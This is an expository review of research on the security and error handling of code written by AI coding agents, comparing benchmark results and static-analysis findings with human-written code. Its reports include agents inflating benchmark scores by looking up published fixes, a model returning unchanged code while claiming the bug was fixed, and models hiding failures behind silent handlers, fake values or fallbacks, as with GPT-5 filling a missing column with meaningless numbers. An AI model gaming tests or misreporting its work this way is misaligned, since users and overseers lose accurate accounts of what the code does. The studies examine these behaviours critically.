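Wu and colleagues reran four of the models on all 450 tasks with a sentence added to each request. The added sentence asked for code that met the functional requirements and was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

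| Model | Functional and secure, original request | With the reminder | Change | Change in functional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 points | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 points | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 points | −3.2 points |

Three of the models left out much of the protection by default. They could write it, and did so once someone mentioned security, with almost no loss of function. With GPT-5.6 Sol, working but vulnerable code fell from 64% of tasks to 41%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed by only one point, which could easily be chance.

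Most tasks still failed, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. The results by vulnerability family suggest that knowledge is only part of the problem. The three models that responded reached about 50% on unsafe loading of data, path handling and memory safety, so they evidently knew the safe method in many of those cases. Scores on request forgery and information exposure stayed near the bottom. An agent can't tell from a general wish for security which addresses an operator wants to block, and a wrong guess could break a tool that has to fetch files from an internal network.

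The wording of the reminder probably matters too. The sentence that worked so well for Claude Sonnet 5 in the crash experiment named the exact property the code needed, but with this reminder the agent had to work out what might go wrong.

### SusVibes and its reruns

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues had already found a similar gap using SusVibes, a benchmark of Python tasks from real projects. They built each task from a commit, or saved change, that fixed a vulnerability. They deleted the feature that the commit had repaired, had a model write a request for it that didn't mention security, and checked the agent's version with the project's own tests.

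The benchmark's first release had 200 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 61.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Zhao and colleagues later had five experts examine the security tests, because some would accept only the original developers' solution. They kept 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. On these, the same agent produced working code for 57.0% and code that was also secure for 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

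Zhao and colleagues added a line to every task in their main runs asking the agent to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. Their figures are therefore best compared with LSCBench's reminder runs, in which three models reached 38% to 46%, rather than with its main results, which they resemble. Claude 4 Sonnet did far worse than those three models, but it is a much older model and the tasks are different.

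Two more specific hints, tried on the original 200 tasks, didn't help the agent. When it first had to pick the likely types of flaw from a list, its functional rate fell from 61.0% to 52.5% and its functional and secure rate fell from 10.5% to 9.5%. When the researchers told it the exact type of flaw to avoid, the functional rate fell to 56.0% and the functional and secure rate stayed at 10.5%. With this second hint, 4.0% of tasks went from vulnerable to secure, but another 3.4% went from secure to broken. Zhao and colleagues think the agent concentrated on security and neglected function. Some of those tasks would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, but there is no sign of the large gain that newer models got from a vaguer reminder.

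One of their examples is a flaw that many reviewers would mistake for a precaution. The web framework Django has a function that checks a password against a stored, scrambled copy, which takes a noticeable amount of time. The agent's version returned immediately if the stored password was missing or unusable. Django spends the full time even on usernames that don't exist, so an attacker can infer from a quick refusal that the account exists.

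In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to restore the code that loads a user's login session from a cookie. Its version stored the maximum session age and read the creation time but never compared the two, so an attacker could use a stolen cookie months later. This is a clear omission, since the function already contained everything needed for the check.

Newer agents are much better at making SusVibes features work. Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, reran the benchmark for Endor Labs, a security company that sells tools for this problem. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor had the highest functional rate, 84.4%, but its functional and secure rate was 7.8%. The best functional and secure rate was 17.3%, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. By June, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed GPT-5.5 in Cursor at 84.9% and 24.0% on the two measures. A change in scoring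 probably explains some of that rise, because the same list puts GPT-5.4 at 21.8% for a run dated March. Compagna's conclusion that security was "essentially unchanged" since the first SusVibes results still looks out of date, though the gap between the two rates remains wide.

Compagna also found that some agents had inflated their raw scores by looking up the published fixes, and corrected for this. Repeated runs of the same agent suggested that scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. Of the original 200 tasks, 21 were unfair. For example, one security test for the template library Jinja expected an error with the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's code blocked the malicious input but failed the test because its error was worded differently.

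LSCBench's tests check the result of an attack, which should keep them from rejecting most secure solutions that differ from the official one. However, none of the benchmark's automatic controls runs such an alternative. For the 252 tasks that no model solved securely, the evidence that the tests would accept one comes from the experts' review.

### The missing human baseline

Neither LSCBench nor SusVibes can show that agents leave out safety paths more than people do. No programmers attempted the same tasks from the same specifications, and the only human results available are those of the original developers. Those developers score zero on security by design, because a task is included only if their code had the flaw, so every agent scores higher than they do.

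The gap between functional and secure rates has a similar problem. An agent receives a detailed description of everything the functional tests check but none of what the security tests check, so some of the gap would appear with any programmer who worked strictly from the specification.

The selection doesn't explain everything, though. If agents made security mistakes in one feature out of ten, unrelated to the mistakes people make, they would be secure on about nine in ten of these tasks, even though people had failed on all of them. In LSCBench, only about a quarter of the working code was secure. So the agents tend to fail where people failed, either because those tasks are hard for anyone or because the models learned the flaws from human code.

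There is evidence that models learn flaws from existing code. The LSCBench experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 copied original code word for word more than any other model. Some of its attempts also failed because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them, which is unrelated to the quality of its code.

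Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where the code needs a memory-safety check. They deleted that code and prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere had the check and one where it didn't. The task was otherwise identical, and each agent tried it five times.

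GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42.0% when it wasn't. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. To pass, the code only had to build and withstand the attack, an easier standard than LSCBench's. The average drop was smaller, at 7.8 points across three models, when agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones they didn't need to read. A general request for security reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

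When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents spotted the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which is more evidence against a simple lack of knowledge. Low benchmark scores may also partly reflect the code the agents are given. LSCBench's function tasks leave the rest of the vulnerable project in place, and the syft agents exposed the password by following the surrounding code. An agent in a well-kept project might do much better.

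*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing agents with people, though on a small scale. It argues that SusVibes puts agents in the wrong situation by giving them the version of a project from just before the fix, when the flaw may have been there for years and the requirements may have changed. *SecureVibeBench* instead traces 105 memory-safety flaws in C and C++ to the commits that introduced them, and gives agents the project as it stood just before each commit. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 23.8%. Here too, the people who originally did the same work had all introduced a flaw.

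Chen and colleagues ran static analysis on the agents' changes to look for other flaws. In 4.9% of attempts, the code worked and avoided the historical flaw but triggered an alert that the project hadn't triggered before. The figure fell to 2.6% when they compared the agents' code with the human developers' version instead, so nearly half of those cases were no worse than what people had written. Agents may add slightly more problems than people do, but the comparison counts only the alerts that agents added, not those they avoided, and about half of a sample of flagged programs turned out to be harmless.

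## Static analysis of AI-written and human-written code

Security benchmarks rarely include people who did the same tasks as the models. Static analysis makes it easier to compare the two because the same rules can run over code from either source. The results depend on which faults the rules can detect. This short Java function, which renames an old log file and then reads a setting, has three faults that such rules commonly check for.

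```java
void startNewLog(File log) {
    log.renameTo(new File("old.log"));
    try {
        FileReader in = new FileReader("settings.txt");
        level = in.read();
        in.close();
    } catch (IOException e) { }
}
```

An analyser parses source code into a tree in which every call, statement and handler is a node. The empty catch block is the easiest fault to find, since the analyser only has to check for a handler with nothing inside it. PMD, a Java analyser, does this with its EmptyCatchBlock rule.

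An analyser needs some knowledge of the library to find the unchecked return value. Java's renameTo usually returns false on failure instead of raising an exception, so after a failed rename this program would carry on as if it had renamed the log. An analyser with a list of such functions can flag any call whose result the program ignores.

The unclosed file is harder to spot because the code does call close. The analyser has to follow every path from the line that opens the file to the end of the function. If the read throws an exception, the program jumps to the catch block and skips the close, so the file stays open. Java's try-with-resources statement prevents this by closing the file on every path.

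None of these alerts is a confirmed bug. The empty handler does no harm if the settings file is optional and a sensible default is already set. A program that exits after a second can usually leave a file open, because the operating system will close it.

Static analysers are also much better at finding bad error handlers than missing ones. A call without a handler is often correct, as in the bare version of the balance function, so a rule that flagged every such call would raise too many false alarms. This seriously limits what static analysis can show about whether models omit error handling.

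### AI code in real repositories

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human code from the same projects. Repositories seldom label AI code, so the researchers searched GitHub for comments in which developers mentioned an AI tool, using 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT". The search covered code dated up to the end of 2025.

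The first search returned 44,616 files, many of them irrelevant. For example, a file may mention ChatGPT because its program sends questions to it. Mao and colleagues removed such cases with a set of rules, had a language model judge the unclear ones, and labelled the rest by hand, which left 19,816 files. They then matched each comment to the code it described, since a comment directly above a function usually describes that function and one at the top of a file the whole file. When they checked samples by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files matched their comments' claims of AI authorship.

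Each piece of AI code was matched with up to two pieces of human code from the same repository and in the same language. The human code was written after the project had reached a mature size but before the first known use of AI there. The search for matches began in the same or nearby folders, and their length was kept within 20% of the AI code's where possible. The final set contained 36,855 functions and similar units written by AI and 65,391 written by people, along with 7,471 AI-written files and 15,424 human-written files.

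In one study, CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52 per thousand lines respectively.

Roughly two-thirds of the overall gap comes from two kinds of untidiness, values that the program never uses and code that can never run. These were the two most common alert types in both groups, making up 51.0% of the human alerts and 44.6% of the AI ones. There were about 6.9 such alerts per thousand lines of human code and 4.5 per thousand lines of AI code. Without them, human code still had more alerts, at 6.6 per thousand lines against 5.6.

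AI and human code nearly tied on high-risk alerts overall, but the results differed by language. AI code had more of these alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. A single-language study's conclusion about whether AI code was safer would therefore depend on the language it covered.

### Shares, rates and unclosed files

Error handling appears in the breakdown by CWE type. Uncaught exceptions (CWE-248) and errors detected but not acted on (CWE-390) made up a larger share of the AI alerts than of the human ones. Resources that the program never releases (CWE-772), such as open files and connections, made up a larger share of the human alerts. Mao and colleagues take the first result to mean that AI code has more exception-handling problems, but a share can't establish that on its own. The rate also depends on the total:

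```
alerts of one type per 1,000 lines = all alerts per 1,000 lines × share of that type
```

Human code had 35% more alerts per line, so an alert type's share would have to be 35% larger in AI code for the two rates to be equal. If, for illustration, uncaught exceptions made up 4% of the human alerts and 5% of the AI alerts, the rates would be 0.54 per thousand lines for human code and 0.50 for AI code. AI code would then have slightly fewer uncaught exceptions per line, even though they made up a larger share of its alerts. The published shares therefore don't show whether AI code had more uncaught exceptions per line or only fewer alerts of other types.

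Alerts for unreleased resources made up a smaller share of all alerts in AI code than in human code, and AI code had fewer alerts per line overall, so it must also have had fewer unreleased-resource alerts per line. This is some evidence against the idea that AI-written code generally neglects cleanup, at least once it has reached a repository.

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, researchers at Sonar ran the company's own analyser, SonarQube, on raw model answers to 4,442 Java tasks. Resource handling, which includes cleanup, accounted for a larger share of the bugs in Claude Sonnet 4's code (15.1%) than in Llama 3.2 90B's (12.9%). But Llama had nearly twice as many bugs per line, so it had more resource bugs per thousand lines, about 0.26 compared with Claude's 0.17.

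Raw counts can mislead in the same way. Sonar's paper reports how often one SonarQube rule, which flags unclosed files, streams and connections, fired in code from three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most findings, but it had also written by far the most code.

| Model | Unclosed-resource findings | Lines of Java | Findings per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 370,816 | 1.5 |
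| GPT-4o | 25 | 209,994 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50 | 196,927 | 2.5 |

SonarQube puts these findings in its most severe category, "Blocker", because a server that keeps opening files without closing them will eventually be unable to open any more. They are rare, with one for every 4,000 to 8,400 lines. The study included no human code, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer files open in the same tasks. CodeQL's figures for human code can't be used for the comparison either, because two analysers with different rules will give different counts for the same code.

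Sonar's researchers suggest that models fail to close resources because the code that opens a resource may be far from where it should be closed. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the result on the Active-SWE benchmark, where agents struggled most with bugs in state and resource handling.

### Paired functions from people and models

Cotroneo and colleagues generated the AI code themselves from descriptions of human-written functions, so they did not have to identify which code was AI-written. They sorted their alerts with Orthogonal Defect Classification, an established scheme that groups faults by the kind of correction they need. Its "Checking" class covers faulty validation and error handling. They assigned 23 Python rules to this class, including one for web requests without a timeout, and 26 Java rules, including EmptyCatchBlock.

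Checking was a sizeable class of alerts in the human Java code, although the "Algorithm" class was much larger, with about 96,000 of 202,000 alerts. The Checking class leaves out some error handling. For example, the researchers put a Python rule about badly raised exceptions under Algorithm. Comparing Checking totals therefore shows only part of how people and models handle errors.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo later extended their work to C in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), bringing the total to 787,562 human-written functions, each with versions by three models. DeepSeek-Coder's C code had 22,698 Checking alerts, while the C code from human programmers and the other two models had between 4,360 and 7,583 each. One rule, which flags code that ignores a return value that may report an error, produced 17,010 of DeepSeek-Coder's alerts. Without those alerts, its count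 would have been in the same range as the others.

Only one model therefore tended to ignore return values; gpt-oss-20B and Qwen2.5-Coder did not. These two look slightly worse per line, because their functions were only about half as long as the human ones. Given that range, the human code had at most about 1.0 Checking alerts per thousand lines, and gpt-oss-20B had at least about 1.1. The human code thus had fewer of these alerts per line than all three models, though perhaps only slightly fewer.

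DeepSeek-Coder also had 74,252 Checking alerts in Java, almost a third of its total. Its most frequent Java alerts included about 38,000 for leftover print statements and 14,000 for printing exception details to the screen. The researchers probably counted these as Checking, in which case many of the Checking alerts concern debugging output rather than missing checks.

In Python, exception-handling alerts were more prominent in the human code. One of the five most common human alerts, with 10,108 cases, was for a handler that raises a new exception without linking it to the original one. This minor fault makes the cause of a failure harder to trace, and it can occur only in code that has a handler. The human code may therefore have more of these alerts partly because people handle errors more often.

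A second analyser, Semgrep, found an even larger disparity for CWE-754, improper checks for unusual conditions. It flagged 13,157 cases in the human-written Python, about half of all security findings in that code, compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's Python and 528 in DeepSeek-Coder's. In their earlier paper, Cotroneo and colleagues saw this as confirmation that human programmers often leave out exception handling.

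That conclusion is too strong, because Semgrep gave almost all of these findings its lowest severity rating, for patterns that may or may not matter in context. Qwen2.5-Coder also had 8,214 cases in much shorter functions. Adjusting for average function length gives roughly 3.6 cases per thousand lines for people, 0.8 for ChatGPT and 4.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so the biggest difference is between two of the models.

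These models are old, and the ChatGPT answers in Python and Java came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions that were hardest for the earlier models. Its code was nearly as long as the human code in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C. It had 933 defect alerts, compared with 947 for the human code, and the distribution across defect classes was similar.

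Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than humans on security. Semgrep flagged its code in 30.2% of the tasks and the human code in 22.7%. The difference was clearest in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) and came partly from command injection. Newer models may no longer write the very short functions that left little room for checks in earlier models' code, but some security gaps remain. The test covered only 200 tasks per language, and they were not typical because the researchers chose them for their difficulty.

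### Patches for open-source C projects

Null-pointer faults are a good test for missing checks. A null pointer points to nothing, and a C program that tries to use one will usually crash, so careful programmers check for null first. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted such faults in 212 small changes to eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Most of the changes were bug fixes. Three models received the file, the name of the function and the original developers' description of the change, and each had one attempt.

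| Author | Null-pointer alerts | All alerts | Empty or partial patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | 23 | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 159 | 0 |
| Ministral3 | 16 | 188 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9 | 53 | 44 |

On these figures, all three models left fewer null-pointer faults than people did. Qwen3-Coder left the fewest, but that is weak evidence of how carefully it writes, because it left less code to flag. It produced empty or incomplete patches for 44 changes and nothing for another 14, in the encryption library wolfSSL, because the files were too large for the researchers' laptop.

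GPT-4o had no empty or partial patches by this count, which makes it a fairer comparison, though still a poor one. Of its 159 alerts, 71 were for basic mistakes that stop a program from compiling, such as using names that don't exist. No project would have accepted a human change that contained them. The human alerts were also concentrated, with 56 of the 61 in FFmpeg. The null-pointer counts don't support the claim that models leave out null checks more than people do, but they are too small and uneven to refute it.

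Chong and colleagues then inspected every patch by hand, and the results were much worse than those from the alerts or the tests. GPT-4o's code passed the projects' own tests in 124 of the 143 cases where they could run them, but they judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct. The developers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so the tests passed even when the bug was still there.

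In one example from a data structure library, the program compares two keys without checking whether the first is null. The developers added the check. GPT-4o received a description that explained when the crash occurred but did not mention a null check, so fixing the bug required identifying the missing check. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and its output claimed that the problem was fixed.

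Two other examples involve cleanup after errors. In the library libhl, a function leaked memory after certain failures. The fix required freeing two items in different places, but GPT-4o freed only the first. In the library jansson, a function freed a string and then used it in an error message. The fix is to write the message before freeing the string, but none of the three models did this.

A simple search for missing error handling would have missed the bug in jansson's error message, because the function detects the error, reports it and cleans up. But it cleans up before it reports the error, and an analyser can catch this only by tracking what happens to the memory along the error path.

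### Handlers that can never run

Error handling can also be present and useless. This Python function is meant to read a limit from a file and return 10 if the file doesn't contain a number:

```python
def read_limit(path) -> int:
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not read limit")
    except ValueError:
        return 10
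```

Python tries the handlers in order, and the first one catches almost everything, including the ValueError that a file of letters would cause. The second handler therefore never runs, and the function never returns 10. The first handler also returns nothing after writing the warning, so the caller gets an empty value instead of the whole number declared in the first line.

*The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) includes both dead error handling and error branches that don't return a value in its classification of AI coding mistakes. The paper uses "patchwork" to mean code whose pieces each look fine alone but don't fit together. It lists dead error handling under control-flow failures, along with handlers that catch too much and needless null checks. It puts the missing return values in a separate category, for code that fails to supply what it declares.

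To find such faults, an analyser builds a graph of every route through the function, including the routes taken when an operation raises an exception. A handler that no route reaches is dead code. To find missing return values, Mothukuri and Parizi check functions that declare a return value for routes that end without one. They exclude branches that deliberately raise the error again or stop the program, since those don't need to return anything. For control flow, they combine their own checks with existing analysers because neither catches enough alone.

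They tested the method on 336 pieces of code from two leading models and on 43 AI-written repositories. They report that type checkers, tests and security scanners missed the vast majority of the failures. But that result combines all eight of their failure categories, including references to software packages that don't exist, and they expect ordinary tools to catch some of the control-flow failures.

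They also describe dead code as a common human fault that models make worse, but samples made up only of AI code can't establish that. In the repository data from Mao and colleagues, alerts for dead code and unused values were more frequent per line in human code than in AI code. These alerts cover every kind of dead code, though, so models could still leave more dead handlers than people do.

### Why laboratory code and merged code differ

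The two large comparisons with human code disagree most clearly on Java. When Cotroneo and colleagues had models write functions from descriptions, Semgrep flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the models' versions. In the other comparison, which used code from repositories, AI-written Java had fewer high-risk alerts than human Java. The two studies used different analysers, and the code got into their samples in almost entirely different ways.

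Developers may discard a model's bad answer and ask again or write the code themselves, so the bad answer never reaches the repository. They also choose where to use AI. Mao and colleagues found that changes involving AI were smaller than human ones and touched fewer files. Of the changes involving AI, 62.2% were made in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69.4% of the human changes. Developers may have avoided AI when stability mattered most, though their reasons can't be determined from the data.

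Many developers also edit the AI-written code they keep. A programmer may add a missing null check after the first crash, or a reviewer may ask for one. The repository comparison therefore measures the combined work of the model, the developer and perhaps a reviewer, and can't separate their contributions. A laboratory study measures the model's work alone, but usually under worse conditions than a real user would create. In the paired studies, the models were given a description and the first line of a function but nothing from the surrounding project. A model without access to the project's logging system is more likely to print its errors to the screen.

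Code length also affects these comparisons. Mao and colleagues matched AI code with human code of similar size, whereas the early models in the paired studies wrote functions about half as long as the originals. Much of what they left out may have been checks and error handling, so a model that omits a great deal can look good on alert counts. Matching on size reduces this problem but may also hide a real difference, because it compares short AI functions with short human ones without considering how long the function should have been.

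The models in the paired studies were also older than many in use by the end of 2025. The near-human defect count of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that some of the disagreement is out of date. But ChatGPT also accounts for most of the labelled code in the repositories, and that code may have come from any version released by the end of 2025.

Relying on developers to declare their AI use also biases the sample. Developers who write "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be unusually careful, or they may be warning colleagues about code they don't fully understand. Most people who use AI probably leave no such comment, and nobody knows how their code compares. A search for these comments will also miss most of the work of coding agents, which can change dozens of files without leaving one in any of them. When human code is mislabeled as AI-written, the two groups look more alike than they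 are.

Although the AI-involved files had fewer alerts, developers changed them more often than the human-written ones over the following 30 and 90 days, and were slightly more likely to make a change described as a fix. Most files needed few changes, and a minority needed many. Mao and colleagues didn't sort the fixes by cause, so some may have added missing error handling that CodeQL has no rule to detect.

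## Errors that are caught and then hidden

Many programmers who use coding agents every day make the opposite complaint. They say recent models handle too many errors, which hides faults that a crash would have revealed. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this complaint in an October 2025 social media post. He wrote that models come out of training "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exceptions are. In a second post, he joked about an agent that added excessive precautions to the division of one number by another.

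Some replies described models hiding errors, which is worse than clutter. One programmer reported that recent models insert fake values so that a function can never fail, and that he has to tell them errors are appropriate. Another was pleased with Claude Sonnet 4.5's defensive style because earlier models had swallowed so many exceptions. The posts drew thousands of likes, so the complaint was clearly familiar, but likes don't measure how often models do this or whether people do it less.

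Unnecessary checks around a division do little harm beyond wasting a reader's time, but a fake value can do a lot. Suppose a model writes a function that looks up a product's price in a database, and if the lookup causes any error, the function catches it, logs a warning and returns 0. If the model also misspells the name of the database table, every lookup fails, but the program still runs and the shop charges nothing for its products. A test that only checks whether the page loads will pass. If the function didn't catch the error, the first test run would crash and someone would quickly correct the spelling. The handler here hides a mistake in the model's own code, whereas the balance function that returned 0 hid a failure in someone else's service.

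### Fallbacks that spoil experiments

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Goedecke describes asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The Louvain method, a standard tool for this, finds clusters of items with many links among them. In his experience, an agent given such a task also adds a simpler routine in case the method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. A user who looks only at the output may not know which routine produced it.

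He reports the same habit in Claude Code and Copilot. When they write an app that sends a question to an AI model, they add a canned answer to show if the request fails. They write a program that collects data from an online service and fills any gaps with placeholders, and they back up a sophisticated spam detector with a crude keyword check.

Goedecke finds this only annoying in production work, because a programmer can remove the fallbacks before submitting the code. It matters more when someone is testing an idea, because people rarely read experimental code line by line. If the new method crashes and the fallback runs, the benchmark measures the fallback, and the programmer may wrongly reject or keep the idea.

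*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a case from a system that writes and revises small programs for a character in the game Minecraft. One program had to dig up gravel to get flint. If the approved digging routine wasn't available, the program called a lower-level command directly, which bypassed the system's normal way of reporting failures. The system's automatic feedback recommended failing with a visible error instead, and the revised program did so. Such fallbacks are especially harmful in a system that learns from its errors, because they hide those errors.

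Error messages can also lose information gradually as software components pass them along. *When Errors Become Narratives* examines agent software in which an evening summary failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Other jobs had used up the free quota of a backup AI provider, and the provider's reply included that reason. One component wrapped the reply in a generic error, the next didn't read the text inside, and the last kept only the error number and its standard label. Each step was reasonable by itself and none ignored the error, but the person who received the alert learned nothing useful from it.

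*The Coming Loop* (2026), a programmer's essay, argues that adding error handlers is often the wrong fix. If a program sometimes saves a malformed record, a model tends to add code to handle malformed records wherever the program reads them. A better fix would make it impossible to save one. The essay says models keep handling such errors even after the design has ruled them out, which fits the needless guards that Luo and colleagues measured in their benchmark. It also reports little improvement and perhaps some decline, since agents now work for half an hour or more without anyone watching. This is the impression of one experienced programmer.

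OpenAI and Anthropic have both written instructions against the habit. The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbids broad try/catch blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the agent to pass errors on or make them visible. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is aimed more at excessive handling, with a sample prompt that tells Claude not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen". These instructions are better evidence than a viral joke, because companies seldom forbid something their models never do, but neither document gives a rate. Anthropic attributes the broader tendency to overengineer only to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

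### The missing column

Jamie Twiss tried to measure the problem with a small test, which he described in *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026). He runs Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders and runs AI-generated code in a test environment. It seemed to him that a job that once took five hours with AI help now often took seven or eight.

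His test used a Python program much like this one, which loads a table and adds 1 to a column that isn't there:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # no such column in the file
```

Python stops with an error that names the missing column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code with no commentary. Changing the code cannot supply the missing data, so a good answer would point out the problem or help him investigate it.

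In three of its ten answers, GPT-4 told Twiss that the column was probably missing, though he had asked for code only. In six others it added code that would raise an error or write an error message into the new column, and in one it returned his program unchanged. GPT-4.1 printed the table's column names in nine of its ten answers so that he could check them. GPT-5 made the program run all ten times by adding 1 to each row's position in the table. This filled the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which looks like data but is meaningless. Twiss reports the same trend in Claude models but gives no counts. Older ones more or less gave up, while newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it.

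GPT-5's answer uses a fallback that hides a failure, but it contains no try block, so a scanner that looks for swallowed exceptions would not flag it. At a lender, numbers produced this way could end up in someone's credit score.

The test is too narrow to show that newer models are worse in general, because ten runs of one request measure only how consistently a model answers that request. The name "index_value" also makes the mistake more likely, because "index" is the usual Python term for a row's label or position, and in some programs GPT-5's guess would have been right. The demand for code without commentary ruled out the most helpful reply. A coding agent could have opened the file and looked at its columns, but these chat models could not. Still, people do paste in an error and ask for a fix, and OpenAI's recommended Codex prompt creates similar pressure through its instruction to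 fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions and finish a working version.

### What AIRA looks for

*AIRA* (AI-Induced Risk Audit; Parris, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human code. Parris noticed AI tools adding silent exception handlers while he was building software to govern AI systems, and he suspects that training rewards such handlers. He built a scanner to find cases in which a program's output misrepresents whether the program succeeded, which he calls failures of "failure truthfulness". In his main example, a function tries to save data, catches any exception, logs a warning and returns the status "ok" anyway.

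AIRA has 15 checks. Besides swallowed exceptions, they cover success reported after a critical failure, lost audit records, settings that switch off safeguards, and programs that catch an error during startup and carry on. One check flags tests that cover the happy path much better than the error paths, and another flags code that retries a change without protection against making it twice. The scanner runs 13 of the checks automatically on Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and leaves the other two to human reviewers. It uses fixed rules, so the same file always gets the same result.

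Parris first ran the scanner on the six AI-assisted company systems where he had noticed the pattern. It produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, and swallowed exceptions were the largest group with 1,239. The audit had no human code for comparison, and Parris had drawn on the same systems when designing the checks, so it mainly shows that the scanner can detect the patterns he designed it to detect.

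### 955 files from each side

For the main comparison, Parris took 955 files from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, and 955 files from GitHub pull requests with no sign of AI use. He matched the two groups on language and file size. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings per file and the human files averaged 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The AI rate was higher in all three languages, by a factor of 2.27 in Python, 1.86 in JavaScript and 1.42 in TypeScript.

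An earlier pilot with 300 files on each side had weaker results. The table gives the number of failures for the six checks that Parris reports in both studies.

| What the check flags | Pilot: AI | Pilot: human | Main study: AI | Main study: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 61 | 43 | 263 | 185 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 15 | 28 | 80 | 96 |
| Safety rules relaxed outside production | 6 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
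| Degraded output presented as normal | 11 | 7 | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 14 | 12 | 33 | 35 |
| Empty values that could mean "none" or "failed" | 7 | 9 | 30 | 32 |

Swallowed exceptions are the only problem that was much more common in the AI files in both studies. Each failure appears to represent one file rather than one finding, because AIRA usually reported more findings than failures. If so, about 28% of the AI files and 19% of the human files swallowed an exception. The difference is substantial, but smaller than the headline ratio suggests.

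People did worse on background tasks in both studies. If a program starts a background job and never checks on it, an error in that job can disappear as completely as one caught by an empty handler. The human programmers also hid errors, but more often by failing to check for them.

The near tie on fallbacks is only weak evidence against Goedecke's complaint. He had said that programmers remove fallbacks before they submit production code, and AIRA scanned files from pull requests, so the experiments he worries about would rarely be in the sample. The check also looks for fallbacks scattered through a program, so it could miss a single bad one.

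### How much weight the ratio can bear

The ratio of 1.8 depends on AIRA's severity ratings, which Parris describes as a rule of thumb. In the company audit, AIRA rated every background-task finding medium and every fallback finding low. If it rated them the same way in the main study, the check on which the human files did worst could not have affected the headline figure. Across all severities, the AI files had 1,196 findings and the human files 914, a ratio of 1.3. In the pilot, the AI files had fewer findings than the human files by the same count, 252 against 279.

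It is also unclear which faults produced the extra high-severity findings. Parris published main-study counts for only some of the checks and left out several that always received a high rating in the company audit, including the one for reporting success after a critical failure. The missing checks could account for much of the gap. One of them concerns uneven tests, a different weakness from hiding errors.

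Files from the same project tend to be written in similar ways, so a few projects can distort the result. The 955 AI files came from 135 repositories, an average of about seven from each, and the human files came from 279, an average of between three and four from each. Parris mentions a limit of four files per repository, but it can't have applied to the AI files, since 135 repositories would then have supplied at most 540. A single project with a policy of catching every error could contribute many findings, and Parris gives no margin of error that allows for this.

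In the pilot, a single human-written TypeScript file had 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. With that file, human TypeScript looked twice as bad as the agents'. Without it, the agents' code looked about 1.5 times as bad, and the pilot's overall ratio rose from 1.32 to about 2. Parris then drew small random sets of the AI repositories to see how stable the TypeScript result was. The AI average matched or exceeded the corrected human average in 51% of the draws, so the pilot shows no reliable difference in TypeScript in either direction. In Python, the two groups were level.

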